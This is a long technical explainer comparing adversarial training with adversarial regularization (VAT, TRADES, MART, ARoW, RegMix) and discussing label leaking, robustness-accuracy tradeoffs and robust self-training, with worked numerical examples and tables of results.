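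### From pixels to words

Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language network uses to represent words. For film reviews, they used 256 numbers per word. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector and perturbed that vector.

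This creates a loophole. The network learns its embeddings during training, so it could make a perturbation of fixed length harmless by making the embeddings enormous. If every embedding became 100 times larger, a perturbation of length 5 would matter only as much as one of length 0.05 did before. To close the loophole, they normalized the embeddings:

$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

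Here vₖ is the embedding of word k. The mean E(v) and variance Var(v) weight each word by its frequency in the training texts. Multiplying every embedding by 100 now changes nothing, because the division cancels the factor of 100.

A radius of 5 worked well in the film-review experiments. The average review has 239 words, represented by about 61,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 1. A perturbation of length 5, spread evenly, changes each number by only 0.02.

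"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" perturbs word embeddings during training to improve accuracy on clean text. It describes the method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any actual words and an attacker who types text presumably cannot reach the embeddings. Later methods for language models, including SMART, R3F, SALT and ARCH, also penalize changes in output when the embeddings are perturbed.

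### Labels or no labels?

The experiments covered two versions of the method. The label-based version adds the loss on a perturbed text with its true label, as adversarial training does. The label-free version applies VAT to embeddings. The main test used IMDB, a collection of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, with 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 for testing. The classifier was a recurrent network, which reads words in order, pretrained to predict the next word in these reviews.

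| Training method | IMDB test error |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Label-based perturbation | 6.21% |
| Label-free perturbation | 5.91% |
| Both | 6.09% |

Worst-case perturbations clearly beat random noise here too. The label-free version did best, but it also trained on 50,000 reviews that the label-based version could not use, so its 0.30-point lead doesn't show that leaving out the label makes a better penalty.

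DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia articles in 14 categories, allows a fairer comparison because every article has a label. The error rate was 0.90% without perturbation, 0.79% with the label-based version and 0.76% with the label-free one. The last two figures differ by about 21 articles out of 70,000, which could easily be chance. When both versions learn from the same data, these results give little reason to prefer either one for clean accuracy.

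The embeddings also changed. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so a network trained to predict words gives them similar embeddings. "Bad" was the third-closest word to "good" in the baseline network, but the 21st-closest after label-free training. If the two words lie close together, a small perturbation can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, and the penalty discourages this.

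The label-free penalty increased the error on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of short snippets from film reviews with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples for training. The unlabelled text was nearly eight million Amazon reviews. The error rose from 17.9% without perturbation to 19.1% with the label-free penalty, while the label-based version reduced it to 16.8% and the two together to 16.6%. The researchers suspect that the penalty on so much unlabelled text overwhelmed the loss on the labelled snippets, so training favoured stable answers over correct ones. The difference in source between the Amazon reviews and the snippets could also explain the increase, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

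## Where do the two training objectives agree and where do they differ?

Adversarial training and adversarial regularization both search for the perturbation that moves the network's output furthest from a target. Miyato and colleagues wrote both in a single notation, which shows that the searches differ only in the target. Adversarial training uses the true label, while adversarial regularization uses the network's own output on the unperturbed input.

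Let e_y be the list of probabilities with 1 for the true class y and 0 for every other class. The KL divergence from e_y to the network's output equals the ordinary loss, so adversarial training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(e_y\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

and adversarial regularization minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(e_y\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

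If a network gives the right class a probability of 1 on the clean input, f(x) equals e_y. The ordinary loss is then zero, and with λ = 1 the two objectives have the same value for that input. Their values diverge as the clean output moves away from the label.

Adversarial regularization needs the ordinary loss because a network that gives every input the same output would have zero penalty. Adversarial training can omit the ordinary loss because the loss it maximizes already uses the label. The attacker may also leave the input unchanged, so the adversarial loss is never below the clean loss. Some versions still include clean examples. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained on batches of 16 clean and 16 perturbed images and gave each perturbed image a weight of 0.3.

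The two methods also differ in choices that the formulas leave open:

| | Adversarial training | Adversarial regularization |
|---|---|---|
| The attack maximizes | loss on the true label | change in the output |
| Separate ordinary loss | optional | yes |
| Labels | needed for every example | needed only for the ordinary loss |
| Radius | set by the attacks to resist | usually tuned for clean accuracy |
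| Attack steps | often seven or more | often one or two |
| Usual purpose | robust accuracy | clean accuracy |

The number of attack steps depends on the purpose of training. A defence needs the strongest attack that the training budget allows. For regularization, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) use few steps in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, because too strong an attack can keep a language model from fitting the unperturbed text.

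### One example by hand

Suppose a binary classifier computes the score s = 2x₁ + x₂ and gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For the input (1, 0.5) the score is 2.5 and the probability is 0.924. An attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.3, which moves the score by at most 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9 in either direction.

If the true label is positive, the attack in adversarial training lowers both coordinates, giving the input (0.7, 0.2) and a score of 1.6. If the true label is negative, it raises both, giving (1.3, 0.8) and a score of 3.4. The attack in adversarial regularization doesn't use the label. Lowering the score to 1.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.037 and raising it to 3.4 gives 0.022. The attack maximizes this divergence, so the result is always (0.7, 0.2).

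| True label | Ordinary loss | Adversarial-training loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.079 | 0.184 | 0.037 |
| Negative | 2.579 | 3.433 | 0.037 |

When the label is negative, the classifier is wrong, and the two attacks move the input in opposite directions. Adversarial training increases the already large error and then trains the classifier on the perturbed input. Adversarial regularization finds the input at which the classifier would be least sure of its wrong answer and trains it to be as sure there as it was on the original input.

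Suppose training can only add a constant to the score. Adding 0.5 lowers the penalty from 0.037 to 0.024 for either label, because the probability changes more slowly far from the decision boundary. The adversarial-training loss also falls if the label is positive, from 0.184 to 0.116, but rises from 3.433 to 3.920 if the label is negative. The two methods therefore disagree about this input only when the classifier is wrong. Correcting the mistake would require lowering the score below zero, and the penalty at zero is 0.098, more than twice its current value.

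For labelled examples, the ordinary loss outweighs the penalty when the two conflict. If the label is negative, adding 0.5 to the score raises the ordinary loss by 0.470 and lowers the penalty by only 0.012, so with λ = 1 training still moves the score toward the right answer. An unlabelled example has no ordinary loss to correct a wrong prediction, and the penalty makes that prediction steadier. This is consistent with the rise in error on Rotten Tomatoes.

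### How an attack can give the label away

In the example, an attack that uses the true label subtracts 0.3 from both coordinates of a positive input and adds 0.3 to both coordinates of a negative one, so the perturbation reveals the label. A network that can recognize this pattern could infer the label without using the rest of the input. The label-free attack makes the same change whichever label is correct.

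Kurakin and colleagues found this effect, which they named label leaking, when training networks on ImageNet. The table compares two of these networks. One was trained and tested with FGSM, which uses the true label, and the other with a one-step attack toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The perturbations have a radius of 8/255.

| One-step attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on perturbed images |
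|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with the true label | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Toward the least likely class | 77.3% | 73.4% |

The first network was 12 percentage points more accurate on images altered to fool it than on the originals. The researchers count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image altered by an attack that uses the true label, but misclassifies the same image when it is altered by an attack that doesn't. They re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier and found up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed these leaks because the attack still caused far more errors than they prevented.

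They think the effect occurs because one gradient step makes a simple, predictable change that a network can learn to recognize. It disappeared when the attack took several steps or didn't use the true label. For testing, they recommend one-step attacks that use the network's predicted label or Miyato and colleagues' label-free search.

Using the predicted label during training worked badly, however. Under FGSM at 8/255, a network trained this way scored 40.9%, barely more than the 37.9% for a network without adversarial training. Training on attacks aimed at the least likely class gave 76.2%. A training attack can therefore avoid the leak and still not be useful. All these figures are for one-step attacks, so they don't establish resistance to stronger ones.

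Some researchers use label leaking to explain why label-free training does better on clean text. Zuo and colleagues found that SMART, a method with a label-free penalty, beat label-based adversarial training on three small translation tasks by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1 points on BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. They attribute the gap to label leaking, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because SMART also restricts how far each update can move the model. They report no direct count of leaked labels.

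### What the objectives become at small radii

If the perturbation is small enough, the loss changes almost linearly around the input. The worst-case loss is then approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_*$$

The star marks the dual norm, which gives the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. It is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries when the max norm limits the perturbation, and the gradient's Euclidean length when the Euclidean norm does.

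This makes adversarial training a form of regularization too. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) average the formula over the training set and obtain the ordinary loss plus ε times the average size of the gradient. They identify the second term with total variation, which image-processing methods penalize to remove noise. Total variation measures a function's average steepness, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures its greatest steepness.

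*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) gives a related result that does not rely on a linear approximation. The paper treats a two-class classifier as the set of inputs it labels positive. The adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk plus a term that acts as a perimeter of that set. The perimeter counts more where the data are dense, so shortening the boundary or moving it to where there are few examples can lower this term.

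The KL penalty has no such linear term. Its leading term is the quadratic one that VAT's power iteration uses:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=\sum_k p_k\,g_k g_k^{\top}$$

Here p_k is the probability of class k on the clean input, and g_k is the gradient of log p_k with respect to the input. F is the Fisher information matrix and equals the matrix H described earlier, as *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) also notes. Fisher information usually measures how sensitive a model's probabilities are to its parameters, but here it measures their sensitivity to the input.

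Writing out the product gives ½ Σ p_k (g_k·δ)². Each term contains the squared change in loss that the perturbation δ would cause if class k were the true label, and the sum averages these squares using the network's probabilities p_k. Adversarial training uses only the change for the actual label, without squaring it.

The worked example shows how good these approximations are when the label is positive:

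| Radius | Extra adversarial loss, exact | First-order estimate | KL penalty, exact | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.0367 | 0.0284 |
| 0.03 | 0.0071 | 0.0068 | 0.00029 | 0.00028 |

Both estimates are good at the smaller radius and too low at the larger one. Reducing the radius tenfold divides the extra adversarial loss by about 15 and the KL penalty by about 126. A KL penalty at a small radius therefore needs a much larger weight to have a comparable effect.

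At radius 0.3, changing the label from positive to negative raises the first-order term in adversarial training about 12-fold, to 0.832, but leaves the quadratic estimate for adversarial regularization at 0.0284. So even at small radii, where both methods add a smoothness term to the ordinary loss, adversarial training penalizes the examples the classifier gets wrong most heavily.

First-order estimates can also be inaccurate at larger distances. Finlay and colleagues estimate an image's distance from misclassification by dividing the increase in loss needed to reach it by the size of the gradient. For the positive example, this gives (0.693 − 0.079) / 0.228, or about 2.7 per coordinate, while the true distance is 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83. The estimate is too large because the gradient is small where the classifier is confident and grows toward the boundary.

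The first-order term also depends on image size. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many common networks before training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Quadrupling the number of pixels would then double the first-order term at the same max-norm radius. In the paper's experiments, this dependence persisted after both ordinary and PGD training but faded under stronger regularization.

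Researchers have used the quadratic form both to defend networks and to measure their robustness. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (2019) adds a training term that reduces F's largest eigenvalue, and therefore the largest KL divergence that a small perturbation can cause. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, use the same eigenvalue to rank networks without attacking them, and report that it correlates strongly with vulnerability. They prove that the eigenvalue is at most the largest p_k(1 − p_k) times the squared sensitivity of the raw scores. High confidence therefore lowers the bound even when the prediction is wrong, so a low eigenvalue is not a substitute for measuring robust accuracy.

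### TRADES, a smoothness penalty used as a defence

The clearest link between the two methods is the defence TRADES. Zhang and colleagues derived it by splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error. Both parts count mistakes, and gradient descent can't use a count to determine how to adjust the weights, so they replaced each count with a smooth upper bound. For natural error, this is a standard loss on clean images.

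Boundary error includes only images that the network classifies correctly, so measuring it requires their true labels. Counting every image whose prediction an attacker can flip requires no labels, and the total is never lower than the boundary error. In the earlier example, the boundary error was 30%. If the attacker can also flip 4 of the 10 misclassified images, the label-free count is 34%.

In practice, TRADES minimizes

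$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where L is cross-entropy and β is the weight of the penalty, which they write as 1/λ. This has the same form as the VAT objective. The proof of the bound covers two classes, and the version for more classes is a heuristic extension. *THAT* (2021) identifies a weakness of that extension when there are very many classes, because classes with probabilities near zero can then account for most of the KL term.

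TRADES differs from VAT mainly in how it uses the formula. Its CIFAR-10 experiments fixed the radius at 0.031 in the max norm and used ten PGD steps to find each perturbation. The search starts from a tiny random change, as it does in VAT. VAT holds the clean output fixed during the weight update, but TRADES lets both the clean and perturbed outputs change, so training can make them agree by changing the clean prediction.

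The weight β sets how much a stable prediction counts against a correct one. In the problem with alternating stripes, a weight near zero leads to the classifier that learns every stripe exactly, and a very large weight leads to the one that always answers "positive". Zhang and colleagues varied β on real images and measured robust accuracy with PGD:

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Digits clean | Digits robust |
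|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by another 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 5 more. On the digits, with a radius of 0.1, clean accuracy hardly changed.

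In the logistic example, a penalty weight of β = 6 would give a total objective of 0.299 for a positive label and 2.799 for a negative one. The penalty makes up 74% of the first total and 8% of the second. A large β therefore mainly affects inputs that the classifier already gets right, while the ordinary loss still dominates for inputs it gets badly wrong.

With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy on clean inputs and 56.61% under a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 87.30% and 47.04% in the same comparison. Penalizing the difference between outputs can therefore produce a strong defence.

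Robustness depended on searching for the worst perturbation. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that compares outputs on clean and randomly perturbed images, and it had 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy. A method that penalizes the gradient had 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy almost matches the 95.29% of an ordinary network, so the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect.

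### Losses that combine both kinds of term

The boundary term in TRADES leaves out the label, so, as *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes, it pulls the clean and perturbed outputs together even when the clean prediction is wrong. Later defences put the label back into the penalty.

MART, a defence from 2020, trains on perturbed images with their true labels and adds a KL penalty multiplied by one minus the probability of the true class on the clean image. In the logistic example, this factor is 0.076 for a positive label and 0.924 for a negative one. The label-based loss pushes misclassified images toward their true labels, so the stronger penalty on them doesn't just preserve their errors. *Improving adversarial robustness by putting more regularizations on less robust samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) introduces ARoW, which instead keeps an ordinary loss on clean images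 and multiplies the penalty by one minus the true class's probability on the perturbed image. ARoW therefore concentrates on images that an attack can harm.

They trained all of these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
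| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |

TRADES led adversarial training by more than nine points in the 2019 comparison, but here it leads by only 0.33 points under AutoAttack and has lower clean accuracy. Once both methods defend against the same perturbations, whether the target is a label or a clean prediction appears to matter much less than the earlier result suggested. MART beats TRADES under PGD but loses to it under AutoAttack, so PGD alone would have given the wrong ranking. ARoW has the best figures in every column, but the new weighting may not account for all of the gain. Its ordinary loss also uses label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one.

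A more recent defence combines a label-based loss with three KL terms. Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, start from fast adversarial training, which computes a loss on perturbed images with their true labels. For each image they also keep the output at the random starting perturbation, before the attack has used any gradients. Their full method adds

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(f_{\text{final}}\,\|\,f_{\text{start}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(f_{\text{start}}\,\|\,f_{\text{final}})+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(f_{\text{final}}\,\|\,f_{\text{clean}})$$

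where the three outputs are those at the finished perturbation, at the random start and on the clean image. The first two terms compare the same pair of outputs in both directions, which allows a different weight for each. On CIFAR-10 the weights α, β and γ are 50, 20 and 20. The third term is close to the TRADES penalty, with the order of the outputs reversed.

Using a small network and a radius of 8/255, they obtained these results at each method's best checkpoint:

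| Method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.65% | 48.93% |
| FGSM-PGK, the earlier fast method they build on | 81.58% | 49.51% |
| RegMix, first two KL terms | 81.43% | 49.73% |
| RegMix, all three KL terms | 80.08% | 49.86% |

Liu and Ojha call the third term "generalization regularization", but adding it lowered clean accuracy by 1.35 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.13. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the full method scored 0.56 points higher than FGSM-PGK under AutoAttack and 2.70 points lower on clean images. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smallest gains could be chance. In these experiments, a penalty that keeps perturbed outputs close to clean ones served as a defence but did not improve clean accuracy, which is what VAT used a similar penalty for.

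## Why are the two goals treated as mutually exclusive?

In *ARCH*, Zuo and colleagues wrote that defending against attacks and encouraging smooth predictions are "usually treated as mutually exclusive", citing *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020). Both papers are instead about the conflict between robust accuracy and clean accuracy. Neither group set out to study whether smoother predictions make a model easier or harder to attack.

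### How smoothness entered the claim

Language researchers mostly penalize unsmooth predictions because doing so raises clean accuracy. Zuo and colleagues state this aim and concede that their perturbations may be too weak to count as strong attacks. If robustness reduces clean accuracy, then smoothing for clean accuracy and training for robustness seem to be incompatible goals.

That would be a conflict between the researchers' aims, not between smoothness and robustness. VAT and TRADES show that a penalty on changes in the output can serve either aim. Saying that the two goals are "usually treated" as mutually exclusive also describes a habit among researchers, which is a weaker claim than saying that no model can achieve both.

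*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, also describes a significant trade-off between robustness and accuracy, in which increasing one decreases the other. One of the studies it covers, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), compares 18 existing ImageNet classifiers and finds that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. One of the study's fitted curves implies that fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes a perturbation about a third as large as fooling one with 60% accuracy.

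The same study suggests that one reason may be that accurate networks are more sensitive to the details that separate similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and attackers can exploit that sensitivity. If so, smoothness and robustness don't conflict here, since a network that gains accuracy this way loses both.

### Accuracy from fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the conflict between robust and clean accuracy can be unavoidable. Its example is a classification problem with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each a random number whose average is very close to zero but has the same sign as the label.

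Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier can be right 99.87% of the time by averaging the weak features, without using the strong one.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature against the label, from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign doesn't change.

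| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

No way of combining the features avoids this tradeoff. In about 50 of 1,000 clean inputs, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones, and the weak ones are nearly always right. After the attack, they disagree in about 950 inputs, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases because the attacked weak features have the same distribution as weak features from the other class.

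If the classifier sides with the strong feature in a fifth of all disagreements, it gets about 10 of the 1,000 clean inputs wrong and at most 190 of the attacked inputs right. Its clean accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is 19%. If it always sides with the strong feature, both are 95%. In general, for a strong feature that is right with probability p, a classifier with clean error δ satisfies

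$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. This limit comes from the data distribution and applies even when the distribution is known exactly, so more training data doesn't raise it.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the training method affects both clean and robust accuracy. They consider a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, when the strong feature is right with probability p, which is at most 97.5%, and the weak features are slightly more informative than above. Ordinary training gives the classifier more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes it rely on the strong feature, so both accuracies equal p.

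Nothing in the example suggests that smoothness hurts robustness. Moving every feature by 0.06 changes the average of the weak features and the strong feature by at most 0.06 each, so the two scores are equally smooth in the max norm. But the margin is about 0.03 for the weak average and about 1 for the strong feature. Multiplying the weak average by about 33 would give it the same margin as the strong feature, but would also make it 33 times less smooth.

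Evidence from real data comes from linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, whereas adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when those pixels were left out. Adding them back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts, though a linear classifier for two digits is much simpler than a deep network.

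### Does an accurate and robust classifier exist?

In the problem with strong and weak features, no classifier can reach 99% accuracy both with and without an attack. The same is true of the alternating stripes that Zhang and colleagues used. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that it is true of photographs. Researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so a person would label both the original and the altered photograph correctly. People are therefore both accurate and robust, which means the loss of accuracy in neural networks needs another explanation.

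Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection. They point out that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks also use fragile features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks might need those features to reach their usual accuracy, and adversarial training would stop them from using those features. The disagreement is therefore mainly about where a network's last few points of accuracy come from. Yang and colleagues later studied this question by measuring how far apart image classes are.

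Another possible explanation is that networks aren't flexible enough to represent a classifier that is both robust and accurate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues found evidence against this in an earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019). Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on its training images, both clean and attacked. Its accuracy was much lower on new images, and it classified clean new images less accurately than an ordinary network did. Because the network could fit all its training data, they looked for the cause in how it generalizes from a limited number of examples.

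### When more data raises the clean error

Min and colleagues show that whether more training data helps depends on how strong the attacker is. In the simplest version of their model, the input x is one number drawn from a bell curve centred at μ for positive examples and at −μ for negative ones. The classifier multiplies x by a weight w of limited size and predicts the sign of the result. Training uses the loss −ywx, where y is the label, +1 or −1. This loss keeps falling as a correct score gets larger, so it doesn't measure the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

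They train the classifier adversarially at radius ε and follow its average loss on clean test inputs as the training set grows:

| Attacker | Radius | Effect of more training data on the clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | well below μ | falls throughout |
| Medium | slightly below μ | falls, then rises, then falls again |
| Strong | μ or more | eventually rises and keeps rising |

The middle pattern, in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again, is a form of double descent. According to their theorem, the rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. In the strong case, the attacker can move a typical positive input past zero, to the side where negative inputs belong. The classifier is then trained to label such inputs positive, and to label negative inputs moved the other way negative.

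The proof of the medium case has a gap. For this loss, the worst-case training objective per example works out as

$$\varepsilon|w| - wu$$

where u is the average of label times input over the training set. When u lies between 0 and ε, this expression is smallest at w = 0. The formula used in the proof instead gives the most negative weight allowed, which makes the objective larger. With the correct weight, the clean loss falls steadily with more data whenever ε is below μ, and the medium case disappears. The loss still rises in the long run when ε is above μ. The rise and fall is not purely a product of the formula, though. They observed a similar pattern in simulations that counted actual mistakes, with μ = 1 and radii between 0.7 and 1.0.

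They also prove a result about actual mistakes, using a second toy problem, the Manhattan model. At each of several positions along a street, one positive point lies slightly above the centre line and one negative point lies equally far below it. The classifier draws a line that may step up or down along the street and labels everything above the line positive. When several lines do equally well in training, it chooses the one that stays closest to the centre.

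Suppose the points lie 0.2 above and below the centre, and the radius is 0.45. To protect a positive training point, the line has to drop to 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25 around it. The negative point at the same position is at −0.2, so the classifier labels it positive. At positions not seen in training, the line stays at the centre and the classifier labels both points correctly. With ten positions, the clean error is 5% after one training example and approaches 50% as training covers every position. If the radius is below 0.4, the line never has to cross the opposite point, and the clean error is zero.

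These problems are deliberately simple, and Min and colleagues warn that the Manhattan model is unlikely to describe real data. Their experiments use only one- or two-dimensional inputs, not images or text. In a two-dimensional support vector machine, more data raised the clean loss at a radius of 0.7, even though the signal in each coordinate was 1, so the harmful range can begin below the signal strength. In one-dimensional regression, the threshold was between 0.6 and 0.8 for one input distribution and between 4 and 7 for another.

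The weak case matters most for the claim in *ARCH*. Raghunathan and colleagues interpret it as a trade-off that comes from limited data and vanishes with unlimited data. In the strong case, they say, the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer. On this reading, whether the two goals conflict depends on the perturbation radius and the amount of data, so they are not mutually exclusive in general.

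### A staircase that looks like a line

In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a problem in which the correct function is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training still does worse with few examples. The inputs are mostly whole numbers, and the correct output for a whole number is the number itself. A small shift in the input doesn't change the correct output, so 3 and 3.1 both have the output 3. The correct function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number.

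Ordinary training on a few points fits a straight line, which ignores the steps but is right at every whole number, where nearly all the data lie. Adversarial training has to make the function flat around each training point. With few points, this produces a complicated curve that has large errors between and beyond them. In simulations with 40 examples, the robust model had higher clean error than the standard model. With 25,000 examples, it had learned almost the whole staircase and had the lower clean error.

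If the correct output is the same everywhere, the staircase becomes a flat line, and adversarial training reduces the clean error at every sample size. Requiring the output to stay constant near each example then helps the model ignore noise. The same requirement can therefore help or harm, depending on whether it makes the function the model must learn simpler or more complicated. Poor optimization is not the cause, because the training loss in these problems has no local minima worse than the global minimum.

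They then trained CIFAR-10 networks on subsets of different sizes. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the number of images grew. They concluded that enough data should close the gap, but this extrapolates beyond CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported almost the reverse, finding that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data was scarce and reduced it when data was plentiful. The improvement was greatest on handwritten digits and smaller on CIFAR-10.

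The two groups disagree about digits. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the clean test error, most of all in small samples, and that standard and adversarial training reached the same small error as the data grew. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to different starting weights, which made training work better. At least some of the reported loss of accuracy from adversarial training may therefore come from how researchers trained the networks.

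### How one correct example can do harm

The 2020 paper explains the effect with linear regression. The model predicts an output by multiplying each of three input numbers by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the correct weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1. This example fixes the third weight at 1 but does not constrain the other two. Many sets of weights therefore fit the example, and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 1).

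The cost of a wrong weight depends on how much the corresponding input varies. Let the first input number have variance 1 and the second variance 4, with both averaging zero and varying independently. The average squared error on new inputs is then

$$1\cdot(w_1-1)^2 + 4\cdot(w_2-0)^2$$

For the weights (0, 0, 1) this is 1. The first weight is wrong by 1, while the second happens to be right.

Now add a perturbed copy of the training example, (1, 1, 0). Its correct output is also 1, so the perturbation is large but doesn't change the answer. To fit it, the first two weights have to add up to 1, and the choice with the smallest sum of squares is 0.5 each. The average squared error becomes

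$$1\cdot(0.5-1)^2 + 4\cdot(0.5-0)^2 = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25$$

The model now gives the right output on the perturbed copy, where it previously gave 0. But its clean error has risen from 1 to 1.25, even though the new example was correct and noise-free. The example halved the error in the first weight but introduced an error in the second, where error counts four times as much.

The harm comes from the preference for small weights, which treats the two unknown weights alike, although one matters more than the other on new data. If both variances were 1, the clean error would fall from 1 to 0.5. If the second input's variance were 3, the gain and the loss would cancel. Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general formula for the change in clean error and identify cases where extra correct data is always safe, such as when the variances are equal in every direction or the training data covers every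 direction.

They also prove that clean error can increase a lot only if the correct function is much more complex than the one ordinary training finds. The staircase meets this condition because a straight line already fits most of its points. It is harder to say whether image classification does, because the proof covers linear models that fit noiseless data exactly.

### Robust self-training

The regression example also suggests a remedy. Unlabelled inputs contain no answers, but they do show how much each input number varies, and so which mistakes would be costly. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019 to improve robustness, uses unlabelled data as follows:

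1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labelled examples.
2. Use that model to predict labels for a large number of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets, treating the predicted labels as correct.

The new model's outputs must be stable under perturbation and close to the ordinary model's on typical inputs. In the regression example, suppose the attacker can change any input by (1, 1, −1), which never alters the correct output. A model is then stable only if its first two weights add up to the third, which is 1. Among such models, robust self-training selects the one whose predictions on new inputs differ least from those of the ordinary model, (0, 0, 1). If the first two coordinates have variances of 1 and 4, this means minimizing w₁² + 4w₂², which gives w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2.

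| Training method | Weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Original and perturbed example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.25 |
| Robust self-training | (0.8, 0.2, 1) | 0.2 |

The improvement extends beyond these numbers. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never produces a model with higher clean error than the ordinary model used to predict the labels. The new model's robust error equals its clean error, so an attacker can't make it any worse. The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

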